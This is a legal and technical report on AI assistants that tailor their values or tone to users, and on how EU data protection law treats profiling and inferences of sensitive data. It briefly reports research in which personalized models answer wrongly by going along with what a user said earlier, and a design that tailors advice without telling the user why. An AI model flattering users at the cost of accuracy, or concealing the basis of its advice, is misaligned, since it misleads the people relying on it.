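# Legal limits on AI assistants that adapt their values or tone to the user

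## What does an assistant do when it adapts its values to a user?

A value-personalized assistant is an AI assistant whose expressed values, priorities or tone change with what it knows or infers about the user. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are programs trained on enormous collections of text to continue a piece of writing. They answer a question by continuing the conversation. Two people who type the same question may get different replies, both because the models generate text partly at random and because the assistant may have different information about each person. Using that information raises legal questions about what a company may collect or guess and what it has to tell the user. Legislators wrote few of the relevant rules with such assistants in mind. This report mainly discusses the rules of the European Union, followed by those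 of the United States, China, South Korea and the United Kingdom, as they stood in early December 2026.

Developers usually train a model toward one standard of a good answer for everybody. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) argues that this works for factual questions but fails for advice, where the helpful answer depends on who is asking. AI companies have held a similar view for some time. OpenAI's early statement of its plans, *How should AI systems behave*, listed as an aim that users should define their AI's values "within broad bounds". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that AI would give different answers to users with different values, and that this would make many people uncomfortable (Axios, *Altman says ChatGPT will have to evolve in "uncomfortable" ways*, 2024). Another OpenAI executive, Simo, has since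 warned in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all* against personalization that only reinforces a user's worldview.

### Where the information comes from

A language model does not by itself retain anything from one conversation to the next. The software around it supplies the information it needs to adapt to a user, usually as text placed before the user's question. That information can come from four places.

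Declared values are values or preferences that the user states explicitly, for example on a settings page. ChatGPT has a custom instructions field for them, and according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, the assistant immediately applies what the user writes there to all chats.

Session context is what the user has said in the current conversation. *It's (Getting) Personal*, a guide written for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, describes how developers attach earlier messages, or a summary of them, to each new message without showing the user (Sampson and Bogen, 2025). Details held only in session context are normally lost when the user starts a new conversation. Memory is information that the assistant keeps from one conversation and uses in later ones. The software stores logs, summaries or extracted details and looks up the relevant ones when the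 user asks a new question.

In practice, what an assistant remembers depends both on what the user said and on how the system selected and worded it. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu found this when they tried to plant political opinions in ChatGPT's memory for *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025). ChatGPT stored nothing when they repeated the bare statements up to ten times. After a longer discussion of abortion, it saved a note several sentences long recording the user's support for abortion rights, along with reasons and a position on education.

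An inferred group is one, such as a religion, party or age band, that a system guesses the user belongs to. The guess need not be written down anywhere. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) gave five models pairs of conversations that matched in topic and differed only in whether the user dropped hints, such as a cultural reference, a food or a hobby. Neither conversation named the user's race, gender or age, and both ended with the same request for five films. Depending on the model, between four and seven of the nine kinds of hint significantly changed the recommendations. Hints that the user was Black, or a child, changed the films on all five models, while hints that the user was white changed them on none.

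Yan and colleagues then compared the models' activations, the numbers a model computes to produce each word. The more the activations differed between the hinted and the neutral conversation, the more the recommendations shifted, with a correlation of up to 0.87. The correlation was much weaker where the films did not change. On the three smaller models, they also removed the corresponding activation pattern while the model was writing. This could suppress the shift, often better than an instruction to ignore demographics, which sometimes increased the stereotyping. The models were small by current standards, and the result may not carry over to the models in commercial products. But it does show that a guess about a user's group can shape an answer even when no label exists for the user or the company to look up.

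Such guesses are also least accurate for people who do not resemble their group. In the tests reported in *PersonaMem-v2* (2025), models correctly identified a user's preferences 48.9% of the time when the preferences fitted a common stereotype, 41.6% when they were neutral, and 33.0% when they ran against a stereotype.

### How the adaptation works

The most common technique is to add a few lines about the user to the model's prompt, with an instruction to take them into account. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Misleads*, call this the dominant approach in commercial assistants because it is cheap and works for any number of users. Small changes in the instruction's wording determine how much the model adapts. Under one sample prompt in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), the model may adjust framing and examples but must keep the core answer the same for everyone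 and not force in unrelated memories. Under a more aggressive version, it must always look for a connection to the user and, if it finds none, match the user's communication style. For the experiments in *Tailored to you* (2026), researchers gave the model summaries of past chats or survey answers and told it not to speculate beyond them. Their results therefore do not cover what they call second-order personalizing, in which a model adjusts to its own inferences about the user, which they identify as an important gap.

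Activation steering changes the model's internal activations. A developer runs the model on pairs of answers, one that strongly expresses a value and one that does not, and calculates the typical difference in activations between them. Adding that difference while the model writes pushes its answer toward the value, and the prompt doesn't need to mention the value.

A fine-tuned adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains and attaches to a model whose original weights stay fixed. The usual method is called LoRA. An adapter can represent one value, for use with many people, or one person's habits. A developer can also personalize an assistant by having it retrieve information from a user's stored history. *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory* (2026) reports that, on the same 50 invented users, personal adapters beat retrieval by 47 percentage points at reproducing a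 user's style, while retrieval won by 90 points at recognizing that the history did not contain a given fact.

### Tone, emphasis and facts

In principle, a change of tone does not change the substance of an answer. ChatGPT offers a default personality and six others, including Professional, Friendly and Cynical, and OpenAI says they change the assistant's style without changing what it can do. OpenAI's own examples mostly support this. All seven personalities answer yes when asked whether ants farm fungi. Tone and substance are harder to separate when the question is personal. When a user worries that a message has gone unanswered for an hour and asks if they are overthinking it, the Candid personality replies "Probably, yeah", while the Efficient one says that an hour's silence is not unusual and supports no conclusion.

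The Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection think tank, distinguishes personality from personalization in *"Personality vs. Personalization" in AI Systems*. Personalization covers features that adapt to an individual's preferences, behavior, history or context, while personality covers the system's human-like traits, such as being concise, humorous or skeptical. An assistant can have a strong personality without any data about its users if it shows the same one to everyone. The two overlap when a system bases its personality on information about the user, as in the Forum's example of a system that adopts an English accent because the user's internet address is in London.

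When an assistant changes which values it emphasizes, it also changes which considerations it puts first and what it recommends. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu gave ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, four opinions typical of Republican or Democratic voters in the US, without naming a party, and asked it eight questions on other subjects. When they asked for the world's three biggest problems, ChatGPT listed climate change first both for the account with Democratic opinions in memory and for the account with no opinions. For the account with Republican opinions in memory, it listed conflict first and the environment third. When they asked how to improve America, it proposed border security if its custom instructions contained the Republican opinions and clean energy if they contained the Democratic ones. The study is small, with mostly a single reply per question and setting, so chance accounts for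 some of this, but the pattern appeared with both memory and custom instructions.

Factual content changed much less. Replies about how climate change affects the world were roughly the same for all the accounts. But personalization can also cause factual errors. Sun and colleagues isolated cases in which a model answers correctly without a user's history but wrongly with it, typically because it goes along with something the user said earlier. They also simulated teaching, with small models as pupils and larger ones as teachers. Pupils with a personalized teacher ended up 10.5% less accurate on average. The simulation did not test effects on people, which are relevant to the law of manipulation.

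### An assistant that scores a user's values

Most of these experiments test adaptation to opinions, hints or past chats. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's method adapts to values directly. It starts from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which distinguishes 19 values, such as tradition, caring, achievement and dominance, and arranges them in a circle with compatible values close together and conflicting ones far apart. People prioritize these values differently, and Schwartz does not rank any of them as better or worse.

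The researchers used a survey of 959 people, a nationally representative US sample. Each person read 57 short descriptions of people and rated how similar each one was to themselves, from 1 to 6. A person's value profile shows how much they prioritize each value by comparing their average rating for that value with their overall average. A positive score means the value matters more to them than their values do on average. The researchers then picked 152 profiles that differed as much as possible, eight for each value.

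They also had language models write 1,501 scenarios in which a person asks for advice and two values pull in different directions. For any such question, another model rates the relevance of each of the 19 values as 0, 0.5 or 1. The system then multiplies the two numbers for each value,

s = u × r,

where u is the user's score and r the relevance. It selects the two values with the highest s and aims the answer at those. If no value is relevant, as with a purely factual request, it leaves the answer alone.

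Suppose a user asks whether to leave a job to care for an ailing parent. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Value | User's score (u) | Relevance (r) | s = u × r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tradition | +1.2 | 1 | +1.2 |
| Caring | +0.9 | 1 | +0.9 |
| Self-direction | +0.2 | 0.5 | +0.1 |
| Achievement | −0.6 | 1 | −0.6 |

The system selects tradition and caring. In the prompting version, the model receives an instruction that the user strongly values both, with definitions of each and a note that achievement has lower priority. The instruction also forbids the model from naming the values in its reply. The user would read advice that emphasizes family duty, with no indication that their profile is the reason.

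To measure success, the researchers had a separate model rate how strongly each reply expressed each value and correlated the resulting order with the user's own. A correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Another model scored the logic of each reply from 1 to 5. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model, with 20,064 replies for each personalized version:

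| What the model received | Match with user's values | Logic score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0.131 | 3.995 |
| Age, gender, party and ethnicity | 0.133 | 3.953 |
| Full value profile in the prompt | 0.292 | 3.637 |
| Two selected values in the prompt | 0.372 | 3.811 |
| Activation steering alone | 0.336 | 3.46 |
| Adapters alone | 0.377 | 3.699 |
| Activation steering and the two-value prompt | 0.478 | 3.163 |
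| Adapters and the two-value prompt | 0.522 | 3.41 |

Using two selected values worked better than using all 19, so the gain does not come simply from knowing more about the user. The strongest methods modestly reduced logical quality, though human readers rated the adapter replies higher than the automatic judge did (3.88 against 3.41).

The demographic result matters most for an assistant that adapts to a user's inferred group. Telling the model a person's age, gender, party and ethnicity brought its answers almost no closer to that person's values than telling it nothing. The same held on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (0.067 against 0.064), and on a third model the demographic version did slightly worse than no information. The result needs caution because the demographic prompt asked the model only to tailor framing, examples and advice where relevant, whereas the value prompts told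 it that its output should embody the user's values. The profiles were also chosen for being unusual, so they may include more people than normal who are unlike their group, and religion was not among the attributes. Still, the finding gives little support for relying on a group label instead of asking the user.

With the strongest method, the match was lowest for people whose top value was dominance (0.41), personal security (0.42) or achievement (0.43), and highest for those who put tradition (0.59) or the preservation of nature (0.61) first. Poole and Jahanbakhsh found the group of values concerned with power, status and success the hardest to steer. They suspect the cause is the model's default training, which favors helpful and cautious answers.

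In one example, the advice depended heavily on the user's profile. The user is offered a six-month residency to produce a series on street vendors, but helps elderly neighbors with their medication and a sister with newborn twins. Given no information about the user, or only demographics, the model advised staying. Given a profile high in achievement and self-direction, every value-personalized version advised taking the residency. The average visible change is smaller than this suggests. When 51 people rated replies, the two-value prompt raised the perceived presence of the selected values from 4.44 to 4.62 on a six-point scale. Such questions are also rare. Of 10,000 real opening requests to a chatbot, 92 sought personal advice, and 23 of those contained a conflict of values. The same share would still be a large number of conversations for a service with hundreds of millions of users.

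### One answer, four origins

The people in that survey filled in a questionnaire and gave informed consent, which Poole and Jahanbakhsh regard as a precondition for responsible use. A commercial assistant may get its information in other ways. Suppose the assistant answers the earlier question about the job and the parent by stressing duty to family. In the four versions below, the wording of this answer is the same and only its origin differs.

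- Version A: the user declared these values, by writing in the settings that family obligations come first.
- Version B: the values come from memory. The user spoke about family duty in conversations months ago, and the assistant kept a note.
- Version C: the values come from the current session. The user said a few messages earlier that looking after one's parents is a duty.
- Version D: the user has said nothing about duty. From a mention of a church supper and some turns of phrase, the system guesses that the user is a religious conservative, and it answers as it expects such a person would want.

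In version D, the guess may be stored in a note or exist only as a pattern of activations like those Yan and colleagues measured. The user cannot tell from the answer which of the four versions produced it.

### What current products offer

The large assistants already have the features needed for versions A to C. ChatGPT's memory can draw on past chats, saved details, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. Users can read and correct a summary of what it holds. A list of sources may appear under a reply, though OpenAI warns that the list may not show every factor that shaped the reply. Users can also adjust warmth, enthusiasm, formatting and emoji through separate controls, according to OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT*. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI commits never to intentionally use its standing instructions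 to ChatGPT to compromise objectivity.

The companies treat sensitive subjects differently. OpenAI tells users that sensitive information can appear in memory if they share it. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, turns memory on by default for individual plans, but its guide *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* states that Claude does not store topics such as health, religious beliefs or politics unless the user opts in. In January 2026, Google launched a feature, off by default, that connects Gemini to a user's email, photos and other Google services. *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) states that Gemini aims not to make proactive assumptions about sensitive data such as health. Woodward, a Google vice president, acknowledges that the feature can misread people. For example, it may infer from hundreds of photos at a golf course that a parent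 loves golf, when the parent is only there for a son.

These controls mostly govern stored information. Switching off Google's feature mid-chat stops Gemini from drawing on past chats and connected apps, but Google notes that Gemini can still use earlier parts of the same chat. Turning off memory therefore rules out version B but not version C. It does not rule out version D either, because the models that Yan and colleagues tested responded to hints within a single conversation without a memory feature.

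### Three European regulations

Three EU laws cover parts of this process. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, defines profiling in Article 4(4) as the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as preferences or behavior. Article 9 gives special protection to data that reveal religion, political opinions, health or sexual orientation, among other things. The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online intermediaries, platforms and search engines, including the recommender systems they use to suggest or rank information. Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU can be designated as very large platforms or search engines, which have added duties. Under Article 38, they must offer a version of their recommender systems that does not rely on profiling. ChatGPT has now been designated under the DSA, but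 the added duties do not yet apply to it. The AI Act bans some AI practices and regulates others according to the risk they pose.

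## Is adapting to an inferred group "profiling" under EU law?

Adapting to an inferred group is profiling in most cases. An assistant meets the GDPR's definition if it guesses a person's religion, political party or age group from what they have said and adapts its answers to that guess. The definition is harder to apply when the assistant keeps nothing after the conversation, or when the guess exists only as a pattern of numbers inside the model.

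Article 4(4) covers any automated processing that uses personal data "to evaluate certain personal aspects relating to a natural person". Its examples include analyzing or predicting someone's preferences, interests, behavior, health and economic situation. In guidelines from 2018, the EU's data protection authorities split the definition into three elements: the processing is automated, it uses personal data, and its objective is to evaluate something about a person. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings those authorities together, still relies on these guidelines.

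### The four versions against the definition

The earlier answer about family duty could be based on declared values (version A), memory (B), the current session (C) or a guess about the user's group (D). Software produces the answer in all four versions, so the processing is always automated.

Adapting to an inferred group also nearly always involves personal data, which Article 4(1) of the GDPR defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held in *Nowak* (2017) that this includes subjective information as well as objective facts (Nolte, Finck and Meding, *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*, 2025). A guess about a user's group relates to that user even if it is wrong. Settings, chats and memory notes are linked to an account that belongs to a person. Without an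 account, the company may still be able to identify the user from an internet address or details in the conversation.

Version D relies on what religious conservatives tend to want, but it still evaluates a person, because it assigns one particular user to that group and answers that user accordingly. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025), published in a version for consultation, class behavioral analysis for prediction as profiling, and discuss recommender systems, which often use other people's behavior to predict what one user will like. In another of the EDPB's examples, which is very close to version D, a company infers religious beliefs from visits to places of worship or purchases of particular foods, predicts the person's lifestyle, and picks an advertisement to match. A company makes the same evaluation when it infers those beliefs from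 a church supper and picks the wording of an answer to match.

Versions A and B are less clear, because they may involve no evaluation. The 2018 guidelines read "evaluate" as implying some assessment or judgment about a person, so a shop that counts its customers by age or sex for its statistics is not profiling them. When a user writes in the settings that family comes first and the assistant complies, it is following an instruction, which is hard to call an assessment. The answer changes if the company calculates something from the declaration. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's system did this when it used value profiles to predict what a user would want emphasized in a new situation, which is an analysis of personal preferences. The participants' consent helps to make this analysis lawful, but it is still profiling.

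In version B, a note that only repeats the user's own sentence resembles a settings entry. In Karadal and Keküllüoğlu's tests, however, ChatGPT's memory selected and reworded what users had said. Choosing which remarks to keep about a person already involves some assessment, and using them to answer questions on other subjects, as ChatGPT also did, looks like prediction. Most memory features that tailor advice are therefore likely to involve profiling.

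### When nothing is stored

A company can profile someone within a single reply. Article 4(2) counts any operation on personal data as processing, including use, so version C does not fall outside the definition just because the assistant does not retain the conversation.

The better argument against calling version C profiling is that every coherent reply depends on what the user said before. If a user mentions a nut allergy and the assistant leaves nuts out of a recipe, it has used health data without predicting anything. If all such use were profiling, a chatbot could avoid profiling only by ignoring every earlier message, which legislators are unlikely to have wanted. On the other hand, Article 4(4) covers "any form" of automated processing and sets no minimum duration. A user the system has misjudged is no better off if the misjudgment is based on information from a minute ago rather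 than a month ago.

The wording of Article 4(4) fits a distinction between using a statement and drawing a conclusion about the person from it. If a user says that looking after one's parents is a duty, an assistant that takes this stated value into account when discussing the parent is close to version A. If the assistant also assumes that the user disapproves of divorce and would like a more deferential tone, it is predicting personal preferences, and version C has become version D.

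### When the guess has no label

In Yan and colleagues' experiments, hints about a user's group changed the models' activations and recommendations even though no text named the group. Whether this is profiling depends partly on whether activations, which are only numbers, can count as information about a person.

Nolte and colleagues argue that the format of information does not determine whether it is personal data. A JPEG or MP3 file can be personal data although nobody can read its contents directly, and they think the same is true of information in a model's weights. The data protection authorities of Hamburg and Denmark disagree, arguing that training turns personal data into abstract mathematical representations and probability weights, so the finished model contains no personal data.

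That dispute is about training data that a model has memorized, which can concern anyone and stays in the weights. Activations come from the current user's own words and normally last only as long as the computation needs them. The dispute may not matter for profiling, because the user's messages are personal data even if the activations computed from them are not. Whether the model evaluates the user remains an open question.

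A company could argue that its model does not evaluate the user. Nobody instructed the model to assess anyone; it has learned which words tend to occur together, and its recommendations change as a by-product. The 2018 guidelines require evaluation to be the objective. It would also be odd to hold a company responsible for a judgment that it did not ask for and cannot see.

The opposing argument is that the model behaves as if it had sorted the user into a group, and the link Yan and colleagues found between activations and recommendations supports this. If only written labels counted, a company could avoid the profiling rules by leaving its guesses about the user inside the model.

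The company's purpose in building the system seems the best guide to whether adaptation is profiling. A company that instructs or trains a model to adapt to its users aims to evaluate them, and the absence of an explicit group label should not count in its favor. If a company has tried to prevent such shifts and some remain, the case for calling them profiling is much weaker, though the GDPR's duties of fairness and accuracy still apply. The Court of Justice has not ruled on either situation.

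### Contract, consent or legitimate interests

Profiling is not illegal in itself, but like any other use of personal data, it needs one of the legal bases in Article 6. Three of them are realistic for a commercial assistant.

A company can process data that it needs to perform its contract with the user. In *Meta Platforms* (C-252/21, 2023), the Court of Justice held that the processing must be objectively indispensable to something integral to the contract, with no workable and less intrusive alternative. The Court doubted that personalized content met this test for a social network, since the network could offer an equivalent service without it. A company selling an AI coach that learns about each client over time could argue that adaptation is integral to what it sells. The maker of a general assistant has a weaker case, especially if the assistant still works when users switch personalization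 off.

Consent has to be specific and informed, and the EDPB stresses that withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. Consent to "personalization" in general probably does not cover guesses about a user's party or religion unless the company explains that it makes them. Withdrawal may also be technically difficult, because instructing a model to ignore demographics can backfire. A company that relies on consent therefore needs a better way to honor withdrawal than adding that instruction to the prompt.

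A company can rely on legitimate interests, the most flexible legal basis, only if it has a lawful interest, the processing is necessary for that interest, and the user's interests and rights do not outweigh it. Making an assistant more helpful is surely a lawful interest. Necessity is harder to show, because in *Meta Platforms* the Court asked whether the company could reasonably achieve its aim just as effectively by less intrusive means.

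### Could the assistant simply ask?

When advice depends on a user's values, an assistant can ask about them instead of guessing, and Poole and Jahanbakhsh's results suggest that asking works better. Adding the user's demographic details to the prompt brought the answers almost no closer to the user's values, while adding two values selected from the user's own questionnaire brought them much closer. Those demographic details were accurate. A system that has to guess them will sometimes get them wrong, so it is unlikely to do better. It is hard to call a group label necessary for improving answers if it barely improves them.

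That comparison has the weaknesses already described, and asking has drawbacks too. Few people want to fill in a long questionnaire before getting advice, many never open a settings page, and detailed answers give the company more personal data than a passing guess does. A company could argue that it aims to help people who will not fill in forms, and that asking would do this less effectively.

But an assistant could ask one question when a request involves a conflict of values, such as how the user weighs family against career, instead of asking everyone everything in advance. On Poole and Jahanbakhsh's figures, that would interrupt roughly one conversation in 430. The user would supply the answer, for a purpose they could see. So for ordinary advice, guessing a user's religious or political group probably fails the necessity test, and a company that wants to do it would need evidence that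 asking works less well.

Guessing a user's age may be easier to justify, because a child can claim to be an adult and so asking does not reliably protect children. The EDPB accepts that online platforms may process personal data under their duty to protect minors if this is necessary and proportionate, but it advises them not to store the estimated age or age range permanently.

### Purpose, accuracy, objection and risk

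Even with a legal basis, the company must collect the data for specified and explicit purposes under Article 5, and any further purpose has to be compatible with the original one. Suppose a user mentions a church supper while asking for a casserole recipe. Using the remark to suggest portion sizes is plainly compatible, but using it months later to set the tone of an answer about abortion is much harder to justify, because the subject is far from the original request, the inference is sensitive and the user would not expect this use.

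The company must also keep personal data accurate. The EDPB lists inaccurate inferences among the risks of recommender systems, and a guess based on group membership is especially likely to be wrong when the user does not fit the stereotype. The company can reduce this risk by recording the guess as a guess, with its source, and dropping it when the user contradicts it. If the guess exists only in the model's activations, there is no record to correct, so the company has to change how the model behaves.

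Article 21 gives users a right to object to profiling that rests on legitimate interests. They must give reasons relating to their own situation, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. The right is unconditional for direct marketing, including targeted advertising in or beside an answer. The general right does not apply if the company relies on contract or consent, although users can withdraw consent. In practice, honoring an objection requires a control that stops the profiling. A memory switch alone does not fully stop version D, which can happen within a single session.

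Article 35 requires a company to assess the impact of processing that is likely to pose a high risk before starting it. Guidelines from 2017 list nine warning signs, and processing that shows two of them normally requires an assessment. The signs include evaluating or scoring people, processing on a large scale, using sensitive data and dealing with vulnerable people. A value-personalized assistant with millions of users shows at least the first two. Because the assessment has to cover necessity and proportionality, the company would have to explain in writing why it guesses about users instead of asking them.

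### When is an answer a "decision"?

Article 22 is stricter than the ordinary rules on profiling. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An assistant normally replies without human involvement, so the disputed points are whether the reply is a decision and whether its effects are significant enough.

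The Court of Justice interpreted "decision" broadly in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21, 2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt. After a lender refused someone a loan, the Court had to determine whether SCHUFA had made an automated decision or had only supplied a number for the lender to use in its own decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the law would leave a gap in protection, because the lender could not explain the score and the rule would not apply to the agency, which could.

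Unlike SCHUFA, an assistant that gives advice addresses the person concerned, who is free to ignore it. But the EDPB says in paragraph 84 of its guidelines that showing someone particular content through a recommender system could in some cases be a decision under Article 22. It adds in paragraph 85 that the effect may be economic or social instead of legal, and gives recommendations of housing or job offers as examples. People cannot apply for a flat or a job that the system never shows them. The EDPB also refers to the 2018 guidelines, under which an effect is significant if it could seriously influence someone's circumstances, behavior or choices, last a long time, or lead to exclusion or discrimination.

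These criteria suggest different results for different kinds of answer:

| What the assistant does | Likely position under Article 22 |
|---|---|
| Suggests a recipe to suit the user's guessed religion | Outside. The effect is small and brief, though Article 9 on sensitive data may apply |
| Discusses whether to accept a job, stressing family duty | Usually outside. The user hears reasons and decides |
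| Searches job offers and hides full-time posts from a user it takes to be a mother | Probably inside. This is close to the EDPB's example |
| Explains types of loan in a tone that suits the user | Outside, if the user gets the same information as others |
| Scores a user's reliability for a lender that relies heavily on the score | Inside, following SCHUFA |

Career advice is the hardest of these. In Poole and Jahanbakhsh's residency example, the user's value profile reversed the advice, and following it could change the user's life. But a person who receives advice can question it, ask someone else or reject it, so it would be odd to say that they are "subject to" it. The case for applying Article 22 grows stronger as the assistant moves from giving advice to selecting the user's options, for example by drawing up the list of employers to which the user will apply.

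If Article 22 applies, the company can no longer rely on legitimate interests. The automated decision must be necessary for a contract with the user, authorized by law, or based on the user's explicit consent. When the company relies on contract or consent, it must let the user obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the result. If the decision uses sensitive data, the company needs explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest. Few chat services have staff ready to review an answer, so most companies have good reason to keep their assistants from making decisions that Article 22 covers.

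### The pending reform

The EU may soon change several of these rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The part that delays AI Act deadlines is already in force, but the part that amends the GDPR still needs the agreement of Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. The Council settled its negotiating position on October 21, 2026.

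| Subject | Commission, November 2025 | Council |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis for AI | Legitimate interests can cover developing and operating AI (Article 88c) | Similar rule in a new Article 88bis, with references to safeguards and the right to object |
| Sensitive data (Article 9) | New exception for AI | Narrower exception for data left incidentally in training material |
| Automated decisions (Article 22) | A contract can justify one even where a human could decide | Change deleted in the first draft, February 2026 |
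| Definition of personal data | Narrower, depending on who holds the data | Unchanged, with a new Article 25a on pseudonymized data |

EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, welcomed the February deletions in its *Assessment of the first draft*. It warned that the Article 22 proposal could have made automated decisions easier to justify in contracts. Reports on the October position do not mention that proposal being restored. The February draft kept a new provision that lets a company refuse a request for access to data if it can show that the person intends to abuse the right.

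According to Agence Europe (2026), the governments' draft of April 15 rejected Article 88c outright, whereas the EU's data protection authorities had accepted the idea with safeguards. The governments later changed their position, and a draft of May 21 restored language allowing AI developers to rely on legitimate interests, as Tar and Newman (2026) reported in *AI systems may rely on 'legitimate interest,' EU simplification package draft says*.

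*Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Council's final agreement would let companies process personal data without consent to develop and operate AI, provided they weigh their interests against those of the people concerned. Many companies already rely on legitimate interests for training, and the new article would settle a legal dispute about whether they may. Sensitive data could remain in training material only as an incidental leftover. Companies that found such data would have to delete them or, if that was technically impossible, keep them out of the model's output and away from third parties. This exception would not cover an assistant that deliberately infers a user's religion.

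The Council presents the package as a way to cut costs without giving up protection. Thomas Byrne, a minister in the Irish government, which chairs the Council, said it would "boost competitiveness and innovation" while keeping established policy goals (quoted in White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The privacy group noyb calls it a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. noyb's *AI* (2026) argues that the text presumes a company's interest outweighs the individual's whenever the company uses data "in the context of AI", including old chats and data about people who were never its customers. It also dismisses the added safeguards, saying the right to object and the duty to organize compliance already exist.

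Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia objected to having special rules for one technology in the GDPR. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the final position, but Germany's main complaint was that the text protected trade secrets too weakly.

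Because Article 88bis includes the word "operating", it would cover the answers a value-personalized assistant gives as well as the training of its model. If Cornelißen is right that the weighing of interests survives, a company would still have to show that it needs to guess a user's group. Under noyb's reading, that requirement would be much weaker. Cornelißen also reads the text as extending the right to object to all AI processing, whatever the legal basis. This would benefit users whose assistant relies on contract, where the right does not currently apply, but noyb overlooks this in its criticism.

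Parliament has not yet taken a position. Ströbele Romero reports that Parliament's two lead negotiators were working through more than 1,500 amendments in October and disagree on the basic direction. Marina Kaljurand, a Social Democrat, rejects any compromise on data protection, while Aura Salla, of the center-right European People's Party, wants "a real deregulation agenda". They expected a position in February 2027, after which talks with the Council could begin. That date now looks doubtful, because *Digital Omnibus*, a notice from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported in early December that Parliament had paused its negotiations over a split within the European People's Party.

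## May an assistant infer religion, politics, health or sexuality?

In the EU, a company usually needs a user's explicit consent before its assistant infers the user's religion, politics, health or sexuality. Article 9(1) of the GDPR bans the processing of personal data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. The ban also covers genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. Age, gender and income are not on the list, so a company whose assistant infers only a user's age has to follow the ordinary rules on profiling but not Article 9.

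A company needs one of the exceptions in Article 9(2) as well as a legal basis under Article 6. Neither an ordinary contract with the user nor the company's legitimate interests counts as an exception. The two exceptions that could matter most for a commercial assistant are explicit consent and data that the person has "manifestly made public". How often a company needs an exception depends on how much the ban covers, which the Court of Justice (CJEU) has worked out in a series of cases since 2022.

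### From a partner's name to a doping ban

In *OT* (C-184/20, 2022), the head of a Lithuanian institution that received public money had not filed a declaration of private interests. National law required the country's ethics commission to publish much of each declaration online, including the name of the person's spouse, cohabitee or partner. The Court held that Article 9 covered this publication because readers could deduce something about the person's sexual orientation from such a name, even though a name is not sensitive in itself. Article 9 uses "revealing" for beliefs and "concerning" for health and sexuality, but the Court refused to read that difference as protecting health and sexuality only against more direct disclosure.

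A year later, in *Meta Platforms*, the Court considered data that Meta had collected about people's visits to other websites and apps and linked to their Facebook accounts. Visiting a political party's site, for example, can reveal an opinion even if the visitor types nothing. The Court held that the ban applies whether or not the information is correct, and whether or not the company set out to obtain it. A company therefore cannot defend an assistant's guess about a user's religion by showing that the guess was wrong or that nobody instructed the model to make it, although the second point has some force as an argument that the guess was not profiling.

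The Court also ruled that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time of collection, the ban covers the whole set unless an exception applies. Chat logs often contain both, since a user may ask about a tax form and a symptom in the same afternoon.

The CJEU's *Lindenapotheke* (2024) concerned a German pharmacist who sold medicines on Amazon. A competitor sued, arguing that customers had not consented to the use of their health data. The medicines needed no prescription, so a customer might have been buying them for someone else. The Court held that the orders were health data even if it was only probable that the customer would take the medicine. It added that Article 9 protects whoever the information is about, including a family member whom the customer mentions. People often ask assistants about their parents, partners and friends, and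 a user's consent to the use of their own data does not cover, for example, information about their mother's dementia.

In a later case from Cluj, Romania, the Court addressed the duties of online marketplaces that publish users' advertisements containing sensitive data. A commentary on Mondaq, a legal news site, suggests that the Court's reasoning may also affect advertising in which a company infers such data through profiling.

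The most recent ruling, the CJEU's *Case C-474/24* (2026), decided on July 14, sets a limit. Four athletes had objected when Austria's anti-doping bodies published their names and bans online. The Court repeated its broad test but held that the bare fact of a doping violation and a ban is not, in principle, health data. Naming the substance generally doesn't change this, but it can in combination with other information, for example if the athlete takes the substance for a particular illness without having applied for a medical exemption. The Dutch legal consultancy ICTRecht concludes in its *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) that the same information can be neutral in one setting and special category data in another.

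### What models can deduce from text

If the legal test is what someone can deduce from the data, then language models' skill at deduction matters. Staab and colleagues showed in 2023 that a model could guess facts such as location, income and sex from people's Reddit posts, with up to 85% of first guesses correct. More recent studies examine conversations with assistants and the information that assistants keep in memory.

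In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a model inferred an average of nine personal attributes from each of 240 synthetic conversations. Its first guess was right for 76.5% of the 2,166 attributes, and its ranked list of candidates almost always included the correct answer.

| Attributes | First guess correct | Correct answer among the ranked guesses |
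|---|---|---|
| All | 76.5% | 94.3% |
| Mental health | 74.6% | 95.3% |

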